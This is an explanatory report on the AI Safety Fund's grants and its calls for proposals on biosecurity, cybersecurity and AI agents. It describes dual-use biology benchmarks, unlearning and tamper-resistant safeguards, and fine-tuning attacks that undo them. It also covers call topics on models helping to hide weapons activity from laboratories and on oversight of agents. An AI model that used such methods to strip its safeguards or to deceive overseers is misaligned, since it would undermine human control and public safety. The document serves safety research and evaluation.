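# The AI Safety Fund's grant rounds and calls for proposals under the Meridian Institute

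## The fund, its administrator and the invited first round

The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is a pool of more than $10 million for independent research into the safety of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it with several philanthropic funders on October 25, 2023, the date on OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025. Meridian oversaw one round of grants to researchers the fund had approached, then issued three public calls for proposals, on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

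The same four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for the safe development of advanced AI, earlier in 2023. They introduced the fund and the FMF's first executive director, Chris Meserole, in the same announcement. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

### The money and the terms

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the philanthropic partners as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Later Forum pages list Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, instead of Schmidt. The announcement gave only a total, so it is unclear how much of the money came from the companies whose products the grantees would study.

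The companies linked the fund to a pledge they had made at the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in AI systems. The fund was mainly meant to pay for new ways to evaluate and red-team AI models for potentially dangerous capabilities. Researchers at universities, research institutions and startups anywhere in the world could receive support.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks or questions, so testers can compare different models' scores. Red-teaming is more open-ended. The launch announcement defined it as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. People usually do this by hand, adapting to the model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum says red-teaming differs from benchmarking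 in its emphasis on testing safeguards against an adversary and exploring new risks.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF)'s *Our mission* defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Because the comparison leaves out newer models, several current models can qualify at once. The FMF deliberately chose this wider definition to include more of the organizations that could contribute to its work.

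Meridian was to administer the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of grantmaking. According to Meridian's launch notice, which survives in a copy on the grants directory Granted AI, an arm called Meridian Prime would do the work, and Meridian would draw on the technical and operational expertise of the FMF's member companies. The arrangement put a third party between the companies and the researchers who would test their models. This separation was fairly limited, since the companies supplied part of the money and some of the advisers, and the launch announcement did not specify who would make the final decision on awards.

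### From a promised call to invited grants

At the launch, the companies said the fund would put out a call for proposals "within the next few months" and make grants shortly afterwards. A call for proposals, also known as a request for proposals (RFP), is a public document that describes the research a funder wants, sets out the terms and invites applications.

The fund's first round was by invitation. Meridian Prime announced it in April 2024 in the Frontier Model Forum's post *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The awards went to "solicited grantees" working on new methods for evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models, including red-teaming and benchmarking. Everyone else could fill in a form to register interest. The post also named three broad priorities for future open calls.

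Meridian gave no reason for the change of plan. Inviting people is usually quicker than running a competition, and a funder of work on biological or cyber threats may well want to know a team before paying it. But researchers outside the fund's contacts had no chance at the first grants and had to wait for Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity research dated November 2024, about thirteen months after the launch.

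Disclosure was also late. The April post said that the awards would be public on the fund's website in July 2024. In a progress update dated August 29 in Frontier Model Forum's *Updates*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) counted the initial round as complete, but the first list of grantees seems to have come out only in November. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the FMF's page on the fund, gives that month for an item titled "Update on the AISF grantmaking and upcoming funding opportunity". The FMF later linked a mention of the fund's "initial cohort" of grantees to the same update, as a saved copy in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum* shows.

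A search in December 2026 found no readable copy of the update. The FMF's later announcements do not repeat the names, so the recipients, number and value of the first grants remain unclear.

Two projects still give some idea of what the grants paid for. In *Latest from the FMF* on June 13, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum credited its work with the fund for two benchmarks on biological risk, both finished earlier that year. They were the Virology Capabilities Test, from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, and a framework for bacterial threats, from the research company Nemesys Insights.

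The FMF did not say which round had paid for them, but the dates suggest it was the invited one. The earliest open call appeared in November 2024. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, published in TIME, reports that by February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had published a memo acknowledging the virology study. Three months is hardly enough to judge applications, pay out a grant and build a test with expert virologists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the list for the second round, also includes both organizations, but with different projects. A grant outside either round would fit the same facts.

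### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the test with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. It has 322 questions by the FMF's count, which combine text with original micrographs and photographs. A typical question describes laboratory work that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The makers wanted questions that a web search would not answer, because working virologists pass much of what they know to colleagues without ever publishing it.

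They tested this kind of knowledge because of how past attempts to make biological weapons had failed. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, told TIME that lack of expertise was a major reason for those failures. A model that could give the advice of an experienced colleague might remove part of that obstacle. It might also help legitimate researchers, which is why people in the field call such knowledge "dual-use".

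The results became public in April 2025; OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) is dated April 22. According to Chow, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, and nearly every model in the study beat the human experts. Scores were also rising quickly, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet going from 26.9% in its June 2024 version to 33.6% in its October version.

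The best model still got more than half the questions wrong, and the test was made so hard that experts averaged only 22%. But the comparison between people and models still holds, and a second study supports it. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. On the text-only part of the virology test, the top score rose more than fourfold between models released in November 2022 and those released in April 2025, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

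AI companies saw the results months before the public did. According to Chow, xAI pledged safeguards on virology questions for future versions of its Grok model, and Anthropic included scores from the test in the reports that accompany its models. OpenAI told TIME that it had added new protections against biological risks to its latest models, but did not attribute them to this study. If the fund did pay for the work at this stage, the research moved into practice quickly for a small grant program.

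Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for the text-only questions and places the Beam model among the highest scorers. It counts 279 questions in the full set, 172 of which need images, leaving 107 text-only questions. The FMF gave the total as 322, so the makers may have trimmed the set since then. Benchmarks of this type may become less useful as they age. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer very informative about what new models can do, although a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models.

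A score on the test can't settle whether a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a misuse from beginning to end. The usual way to get closer to an answer is an uplift study, which compares people working with an AI model to people working without it. In the same June 2025 post, the FMF announced a laboratory uplift study with novices, which it was funding with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

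### The bacterial biothreat framework

Nemesys Insights took a different approach, which it and its partner Frontier Design Group described in three papers in December 2025. In the first, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) objected that existing benchmarks were long lists of unconnected questions, ignored differences in skill between possible attackers, and left out the parts of a plot that have little to do with biology.

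They illustrated the first objection with two imaginary models and 100 questions, sorted into ten groups that each measure a different aspect of risk. One model answers 40 questions correctly, four in every group. The other answers 50 correctly, all in five of the groups, and gets every question in the other five wrong. The second model looks more dangerous by total score, but whether it is depends on which five groups it failed, which the total doesn't show.

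To address this, they built a hierarchy of nine broad categories of activity, divided into 27 elements and 117 tasks. The tasks are broken down into 1,361 queries, the questions an attacker might need to answer, and the team derived prompts for a model from these queries. Testers can then trace a worrying answer back to the task it would help with, and a developer can see where protection is weakest.

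The team also cared less about whether a model's answer was correct than about uplift, meaning how far the model outperforms another source of information such as a search engine. On this view, a model that accurately repeats what anyone can find online adds little to the danger unless it saves the user a great deal of time. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from online prompt-writing, red-teaming and older benchmarks. They removed duplicates, checked which prompts could reveal uplift, and ended with 1,010.

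The third paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), reports a pilot on one model. The model refused only about 8% of the prompts, although the researchers would expect a safe model to refuse most of them. Experts rated its answers as mostly accurate but often incomplete. About 10% of the answers crossed the lower of two risk thresholds, and between 1% and 2% crossed the higher one. The researchers concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk and graded it B+ overall by the stricter standard and A- by the more lenient one.

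That verdict depends a good deal on how one counts. The team's central estimate and lower bound both give the 10% figure. Its upper bound is much less reassuring, at 47.6% of answers at the lower threshold and 14.3% at the higher. The breakdown by category doesn't help in choosing between these estimates, because it puts the upper-bound measure above 75% in every category, which is impossible if the overall figure is 47.6%. The overall figure seems correct, since it, unlike the breakdown, fits the separate ratings for safety and completeness.

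The fund said in April 2024 that research outcomes would be publicly available on its website. In June 2025, however, the FMF was withholding this project's dataset and papers pending a review of whether they could help an attacker. The published version of the first paper omits the details of four of the nine categories, but researchers with a record in AI safety can ask the team for the full version.

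## What research the three open calls asked for

Meridian published its calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity on November 18, 2024, and the one on AI agents four weeks later. Together, the three calls list fifteen topics, each with a short account of a risk and the research Meridian wanted. The topics were examples, and applicants could propose other work in the same field. Tel Aviv University holds copies of all three calls.

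### Biosecurity: measuring the danger

Four of the six topics in Meridian Prime's biosecurity call concerned measuring what a model might add to an attacker's abilities. One of these was concealment, since a language model might deal with outside laboratories on someone's behalf and so help a weapons project avoid the usual checks. Meridian wanted benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies testing whether models can hide such activity themselves or help people hide it. The suggested reading came from research on AI oversight and deception rather than biology.

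Another topic was biological design tools, specialized software that scientists use to design molecules such as proteins or predict their behavior. Meridian was concerned that a general-purpose language model could operate these tools itself or guide a person in using them, and it asked for benchmarks and uplift studies of language models combined with these tools.

Meridian also wanted evaluations of models as research assistants, covering tasks such as summarizing research, generating ideas and troubleshooting failed procedures. The Virology Capabilities Test already covered troubleshooting. Such help is dual-use, so it is hard to judge how much of it would aid misuse. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends risk assessments over evaluations for biological tools in the title of a piece on Meridian's reading list for this topic. Meridian still asked for benchmarks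 of those tools and did not discuss the disagreement in its call.

The fourth topic was whether models could help someone get around the controls on viruses with pandemic potential. A benchmark for this would be sensitive, like the bacterial dataset that the FMF held back for review.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

For the other two biosecurity topics, Meridian asked researchers to build protections. The first was "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model's weights altogether. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who can get past the refusal.

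According to the call, the main weakness of existing methods was that they typically fail against adversarial prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). Meridian wanted methods that could resist both.

Most unlearning methods use two sets of text, a "forget" set with the unwanted knowledge and a "retain" set with knowledge the model should keep. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, which was on Meridian's reading list, tested a method called gradient difference that raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set:

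$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The number α sets how much weight the retained knowledge gets. If α is zero, the method becomes plain gradient ascent, which makes the model worse on the forget set and can damage its other abilities.

They also tested Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous text and tries to leave it unchanged on other text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the other paper on the reading list. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. The questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind, so that researchers can measure the removal of hazardous knowledge without publishing anything dangerous.

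A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model has stopped producing it. To tell these apart, Deeb and Roger split a set of unrelated facts into five parts and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining couldn't teach the model the answers in the fifth part, so any accuracy it regained there had to come from information still in the weights.

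With 628 retraining questions, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method they tried on knowledge from the model's initial training. Their standard for real removal is strict. If $Y$ is the true answer to a question that nobody could guess, and $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning, then the weights should carry no information about the answer:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

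The methods did better on invented birthdays that the researchers had just taught the model. This suggests that tests using freshly taught facts make unlearning look more robust than it is.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by altering its inputs or internal activity. According to *K-Bench* (2026), these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. They would offer little protection for a downloadable model, since a user could run it without the intervention.

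### Making safeguards hard to undo

The sixth topic was open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and change them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off external filters on such a model and that the developer can't recall existing copies. Meridian asked for models with biosecurity guardrails that people could not easily bypass by modifying the models. This overlaps with the unlearning topic, because unlearning that survives fine-tuning is also tamper-resistant.

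The one paper Meridian suggested here was by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each training step it simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, checks how well the safeguard has survived, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have worked less well. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimize

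$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is small when the safeguard holds up after an average simulated attack, and the second is small when the model keeps its general abilities. When the team designed the first term to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to block only the first few steps of an attack. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout.

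Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, a clear improvement on safeguards that break after a handful. However, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and cited two earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

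*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) then tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including one protected with TAR and four with other defenses. The researchers tuned each attack to each model and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model was seriously vulnerable to at least one attack, with harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests measured whether models refused harmful requests, so they don't directly show how well TAR prevents the recovery of biological knowledge.

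The most promising results since the call have come from keeping the knowledge out of the training data. Deeb and Roger had dismissed this as impractical because it means filtering an enormous dataset and training the model again. That is still a good objection for existing models, but O'Brien and colleagues found that for new ones, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on data without documents about dual-use biology. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

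However, models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. They doubt that any safeguard can survive unlimited fine-tuning, so the realistic goal is to ensure that tampering takes substantial resources.

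In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made filtered knowledge harder to restore by combining filtering with unlearning during training. Every 50 steps, they made the model slightly worse at predicting some of the text they had filtered out. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest model, of about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. The advantage grew with model size.

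The 2.09 million tokens Glarou and Jaggi used are only about 0.01% of the text used to train their model. That is also far fewer than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when their model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a much larger model could answer specialized questions. Neither number is a general estimate of how many tokens it takes to break a safeguard.

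Other researchers try to gather the hazardous knowledge in one part of the model during training, so that developers can delete that part before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this by controlling which parameters learn from which text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports results close to those of filtering, using a single training run that can produce several versions of a model. A developer could then give trusted users the full version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also points out this advantage. That paper studies filtering in biological models, which are closer to the design tools in Meridian's second topic. For that topic, it was still an open question whether findings from language models would apply.

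Both of Meridian's protection topics therefore remain unsolved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tamper-resistant unlearning as a priority for biological and chemical security, along with uplift studies and shared filters for training data.

### Cybersecurity: tests, people and forecasts

Meridian Prime's cybersecurity call had four topics, all about measurement or prediction. The first was realistic tests of whether frontier models could find and exploit new vulnerabilities, automate complex attacks and adapt existing attack code. New vulnerabilities are a better test than old ones because published accounts of the old ones may be in a model's training data.

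The second topic was uplift studies, and here the call was unusually specific about method. It had three requirements:

- The participants should be representative, with relevant backgrounds and skills. A result from computer science students may not hold for experienced attackers or for complete beginners.
- There should be robust comparison groups. Meridian's examples were people with ordinary software tools, internet access or coaching from an expert. If the only comparison is with people who have no help at all, a study can't show whether the AI model was any better than a search engine.
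- The researchers should identify the variables that affect success in cyber operations with frontier AI. An average improvement could hide a large benefit for one group and none for another.

In June 2025, outside these calls, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio that has a simpler design. According to the FMF, novices attempt a multi-step biological procedure with either a leading AI model or internet access only. This is a fair test of whether AI helps beginners more than the web does. Because no group has an expert coach, the study can't show how close the model comes to a human teacher. It also doesn't test how much AI would help people who already have laboratory training.

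Meridian expected AI to increase the number of competent defenders as well as attackers. The third topic was tests, designed with psychologists and behavioral scientists, that would measure how well models can carry out and defend against attacks that work by deceiving people, such as phishing. Meridian wanted the tests to include images and video as well as text.

The last topic was forecasting. Meridian thought language models might lower the operational costs of cybersecurity and increase the number of attempted and successful cyberattacks. Testing a model's abilities isn't enough to establish this, because the effects also depend on what attackers and defenders choose to do. The call asked for better methods of predicting the overall effect, but didn't specify what a forecast should cover or how to check its accuracy.

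### AI agents: identity, oversight and authentic media

The December call was about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with some independence. Meridian Prime asked for ways to evaluate agents and infrastructure for managing them.

The first and most technical topic was cryptographic protocols that would give an agent a lasting identity. Such a system would probably use digital signatures. An agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the message hasn't changed since. A trusted organization can vouch for who controls the key. If the agent keeps the same identity, other people can link its actions to each other and hold the operator responsible.

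A valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is safe. A thief with the private key could impersonate the agent, and an attacker could change its behavior without touching the key. Meridian therefore suggested combining cryptographic identity with behavioral analysis. It asked for ways to detect both unauthorized changes to the identity system and unusual behavior that might mean someone had compromised an agent.

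The second topic applied similar ideas inside an organization. Meridian wanted systems to track where an agent came from and who had modified it. It also wanted methods to verify that an agent's actions were legitimate, including any changes the agent made to the systems that manage agents. These records would help people notice problems and decide which to deal with first.

Meridian also asked for research on "emergent" behavior, meaning behavior that developers did not expect. It wanted tests of how stable agents are over time and how they respond to new situations. Another topic was scalable oversight, or how people, possibly with help from other AI systems, could supervise agents as they become more independent.

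The fifth topic, synthetic media, fits the call's title less well. It was about showing where a piece of content came from and whether AI had produced it. The call used the term "content credentialing" for several methods:

- Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, with details such as its origin and editing history. A digital signature reveals later changes, but someone can often remove the whole record. The call pointed to C2PA, an industry standard of this type.
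- A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. It can survive when the metadata is lost, although an attacker may be able to remove or forge it.
- A fingerprint is a compact description computed from the content. Nothing has to be added to the file, but someone must keep a database of fingerprints to compare it with.

Meridian asked researchers to benchmark the security, robustness, privacy and fairness of these methods, and to test how well they withstand deliberate removal, tampering and forgery in images, audio, video and text. It did not ask for new versions of the methods, but it did want researchers to study them in combination, which makes sense because each has a different weakness.

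### How the priorities changed

The fund's first grants, made by invitation, paid for new ways to evaluate models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the round gave $4 million to 12 recipients and covered biosafety, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior.

In the April 2024 announcement of those grants, the Frontier Model Forum listed three priorities for future open calls: identifying critical risks from frontier models, assessing strategies to address them, and implementing mitigations. This program was broader than the first round, but it didn't single out biology, cybersecurity or agents.

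The November calls replaced these general priorities with two fields of risk. Most of their topics belong under the first priority, identifying risks. Both introductions mentioned safety measures, but only the biosecurity call included developing them among its topics. The cybersecurity call had no topic equivalent to unlearning, even though the WMDP questions cover cybersecurity and Casper and colleagues treat removing offensive cyber skills as an open problem.

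The December call moved further toward building tools, such as identity protocols and tracking systems for agents. These would be useful even if an agent had no dangerous abilities, because they help people establish who is responsible for it. The synthetic media topic is the clearest match for the second April priority, since it involved testing existing protections.

Meridian explained why each topic mattered but not why it had chosen these fields over others. The University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC, 2024) described biosecurity and cybersecurity as "two critical areas" when it passed the November calls on to its researchers, but it did not explain the choice either. When the Frontier Model Forum announced the resulting grants in December 2025, it gave only a general explanation, that understanding AI systems and building safety tools becomes essential as the systems grow more powerful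 and widely used. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrower projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security research.

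## Eligibility, grant sizes, deadlines and selection criteria

Meridian's biosecurity and cybersecurity calls had the same funding and dates. The December call on AI agents had a lower funding limit and a shorter application period.

| Call | Opened | Closed | Grant size | Projects planned | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | 8 to 10 across both November calls | One year |
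| Cybersecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | 8 to 10 across both November calls | One year |
| AI agents | December 16, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | Up to $500,000 | Not stated | One year |

### Money and timetable

Eight to ten grants of the size planned in November would cost between $2.8 million and $6 million. Meridian called eight to ten grants an initial target and was willing to fund more projects if it received enough good proposals. The lower figure of $350,000 per grant seems to have been a guideline, because the eligibility rules in Meridian Prime's biosecurity call set only a maximum.

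*AI Safety Fund (AISF) Grants 2025 (up to $500,000)* (Ogar, 2024), a notice on the website Opportunity Desk, incorrectly listed $500,000 as the limit for all three fields. A biosecurity team that relied on it could have asked for $100,000 less than the call allowed.

Meridian also offered to share strong applications with other philanthropists if the applicants agreed. A team that did not receive a grant might still find a funder, possibly one with no ties to AI companies.

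The November calls stayed open for nine weeks, but researchers could submit questions only in the first week. Meridian planned to publish its answers on December 9, six weeks before applications were due. Some universities passed on the calls late. UCSC sent them to its researchers on December 4, nine days after the deadline for questions.

The agent call was open for about six and a half weeks, including the winter holidays. University procedures could shorten this time. Tel Aviv University set an internal deadline of January 13 for both this call and Meridian Prime's biosecurity call, which gave its researchers four weeks to prepare a proposal on agents. Meridian Prime replaced the question round with an online form, warned that replies would be slow, and referred applicants to the earlier answers for general points.

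### Who could apply

The calls were open to academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities". Meridian didn't explain how it would decide which companies were mission-driven. At least one research company, Nemesys Insights, received a grant in the second round.

It is less clear whether people working alone had a realistic chance of a grant. The grants directory fundsforNGOs has another version of the eligibility rules, which refers to independent researchers "affiliated with" universities, research institutions, NGOs and social enterprises. In that version, "independent" probably means independent of the AI developers, and a person with no institution might not qualify. All 11 grantees on the Frontier Model Forum's list for the second round are organizations, although this could also be because few individuals applied.

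Applicants could be anywhere except in countries under comprehensive US sanctions, where US law prevented the fund from making grants. According to fundsforNGOs, the same restriction applied to the agent call.

Applicants also had to meet the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign its grant agreement.

### Which models counted

In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum announced that the fund would support only research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. Meridian Prime used similar wording in the cybersecurity call, where projects "must focus on frontier AI models and their deployed versions", and repeated it in the agent call.

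A deployed version is the one customers use, with whatever safeguards the developer has added. Studying it shows what the public is exposed to now. It also requires little help from the developer, which matters because the calls offered money but no special access to models. The disadvantage is that grantees would not study models before release, when a worrying result could still delay a launch.

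The biosecurity call was broader and covered projects on frontier models, their applications or "relevant tools", such as biological design software. Research on a specialized protein-design program would not have qualified under the April rule, because such a program isn't a general-purpose model.

However, the selection criteria in the same call required research to "directly apply to frontier AI models and their deployment in biological contexts". A study of a design tool alone could therefore be eligible but score badly on relevance. A study of a language model operating the tool was a safer choice, and Meridian had described that kind of study in its list of topics.

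The emphasis on frontier models also made work on protections harder. Researchers can't remove knowledge from a model without access to its weights, and the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. A strong open-weight model might still meet the FMF's definition of a frontier model, but models as small as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data would not. A team using small models would have had to argue that its results applied to much larger ones.

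### The eight criteria

Meridian's evaluators were to judge each proposal on impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. Meridian didn't publish weights or minimum scores for these criteria, or name the evaluators. Both November calls have a footer left over from a "draft AISF terms of reference" dated May 2024, apparently for technical review. Meridian may have been working on its review process six months before the calls opened.

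For the November calls, impact meant the potential to improve safety measures, including whether people could use the results in practice. This standard was awkward for the cybersecurity call, whose topics all involved measurement or prediction. A forecasting team, for instance, would have had to explain how a better forecast leads to better protection.

In the agent call, impact meant improving the security of protocols for managing interactions with agents, and evaluating agents' safety and security. The authentication of synthetic media was one of the call's five topics, but neither goal clearly covers watermarks or signed metadata, so a team working on watermarks depended on the evaluators reading the criterion loosely.

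To meet the relevance criterion, applicants had to show how their project related to existing research and to frontier models. For feasibility, they needed a timeline with clear milestones and a plan for handling likely problems. The timeline and plan were important for uplift studies because teams had only one year to recruit participants, run the experiment and analyze the results.

To assess technical qualifications, evaluators looked at degrees, publications, earlier projects and the team's record in AI safety and the call's field. Meridian would also consider people without such a record if their project was "particularly well-scoped and promising", and suggested that they name advisers with relevant expertise. Newcomers, such as an experienced security researcher who had never published on AI, could therefore be considered, but they needed a better project than an established team did.

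The peer review criterion required applicants to plan how they would get comments from other researchers, use them during the project and let the wider scientific community check the findings. It did not require publication in a journal.

Accessibility meant releasing the results openly, preferably under an open-source license. If open release could cause harm or violate privacy, applicants could ask to limit access and explain why, and the evaluators would judge whether the applicants had balanced openness against those risks appropriately. In April 2024 the fund had simply promised that research outcomes would be public. The new rule was more sensible for research on subjects such as evading controls on dangerous viruses.

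Limiting access makes peer review harder because fewer people can check the work. The Virology Capabilities Test offers one compromise. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on the biological safety of AI.

Under ethics, applicants had to explain how they would protect sensitive data and what they would do if they unexpectedly discovered something dangerous. They also had to avoid misleading collaborators without their informed consent. The biosecurity call named outside research contractors and cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely.

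That rule limited research on the call's first topic, which was whether a model could help someone hide a weapons project from outside laboratories. The most realistic test would have a model try to deceive a laboratory that didn't know about the study. If the laboratory has to agree first, its staff will be on their guard. A simulated laboratory avoids the ethical problem, but the results may not apply to a real one.

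The equity criterion covered how a project would advance equity and diversity in the research community, particularly for underserved populations. Meridian gave no examples, and this criterion had the least direct connection to the risks in the calls. Without weights, it is impossible to tell whether it ever determined the choice between two proposals.

### An invented example

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a leading commercial AI model helps people discover security flaws in software. The team and numbers are invented. The team plans to recruit 200 people with relevant skills and divide them into four equal groups. One group will work without help, one will have ordinary software tools and internet access, one will have an expert coach, and one will have the AI model. A year later, the team will repeat the experiment with new participants and a newer model. Preparation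 will cost $150,000 and each experiment $275,000, for a total of $700,000 over two years.

This proposal breaks two rules of the cybersecurity call, the one-year limit and the $600,000 ceiling. Cutting $100,000 would fix only the budget. If the team drops the repeat experiment and finishes the first one within twelve months, the project costs $425,000 and meets both rules. The project could no longer measure progress between models, but the team could publish its materials so that someone else can measure it.

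Recruiting fewer people would be a worse way to save money. If about half of each group succeeds at the task, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of 50 is about 20 percentage points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.20$$

With 25 people in each group, the margin grows to about 28 points, and the study could easily miss a moderate benefit from AI. Removing the group with a coach or the group with ordinary tools would also weaken the proposal, because Meridian had asked for robust comparison groups.

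### Independence from the companies

In all three calls, Meridian stated that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of them would not disqualify an applicant. This assurance was useful because grantees would be testing products made by some of the funders. Without it, a researcher who had publicly criticized OpenAI, for example, might not have applied.

But the promise covers only an applicant's views. It doesn't address who chose the topics, whether company staff helped judge proposals, or whether a company could see unfavorable results before publication.

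An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund described it as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", but also described its mission as aligned with the Forum's own mandate. The fund's independence was limited because the companies gave it money and their experts were due to sit on its advisory committee. According to the April 2024 announcement, the committee would also advise on further ways to share the funded research. There is no evidence that company experts influenced a particular grant, but the calls did not describe any safeguard against such influence.

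The conflict-of-interest policy and the grant agreement might have answered some of these questions. Meridian linked to both in the calls, but a search in December 2026 found no readable copy of either. The calls mention the policy only as a condition for applicants, so it is unclear whether it also applied to evaluators and advisers.

The *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) of Lacuna Fund, another research fund, bars steering committee members from applying for money while they serve and technical reviewers from applying under a call they are judging. It also requires reviewers to withdraw from any proposal that comes from their own institution or in which they have an indirect interest.

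These rules mostly cover reviewers with links to an applicant. The harder case at the AI Safety Fund was a reviewer whose employer made the product under study. The Lacuna Fund also has a general rule that anyone who could reasonably seem to have an interest in a decision must disclose it, and must abstain if the committee or panel agrees. If the AI Safety Fund had applied such a rule strictly, it might have excluded company experts from most decisions, because so few companies make frontier models.

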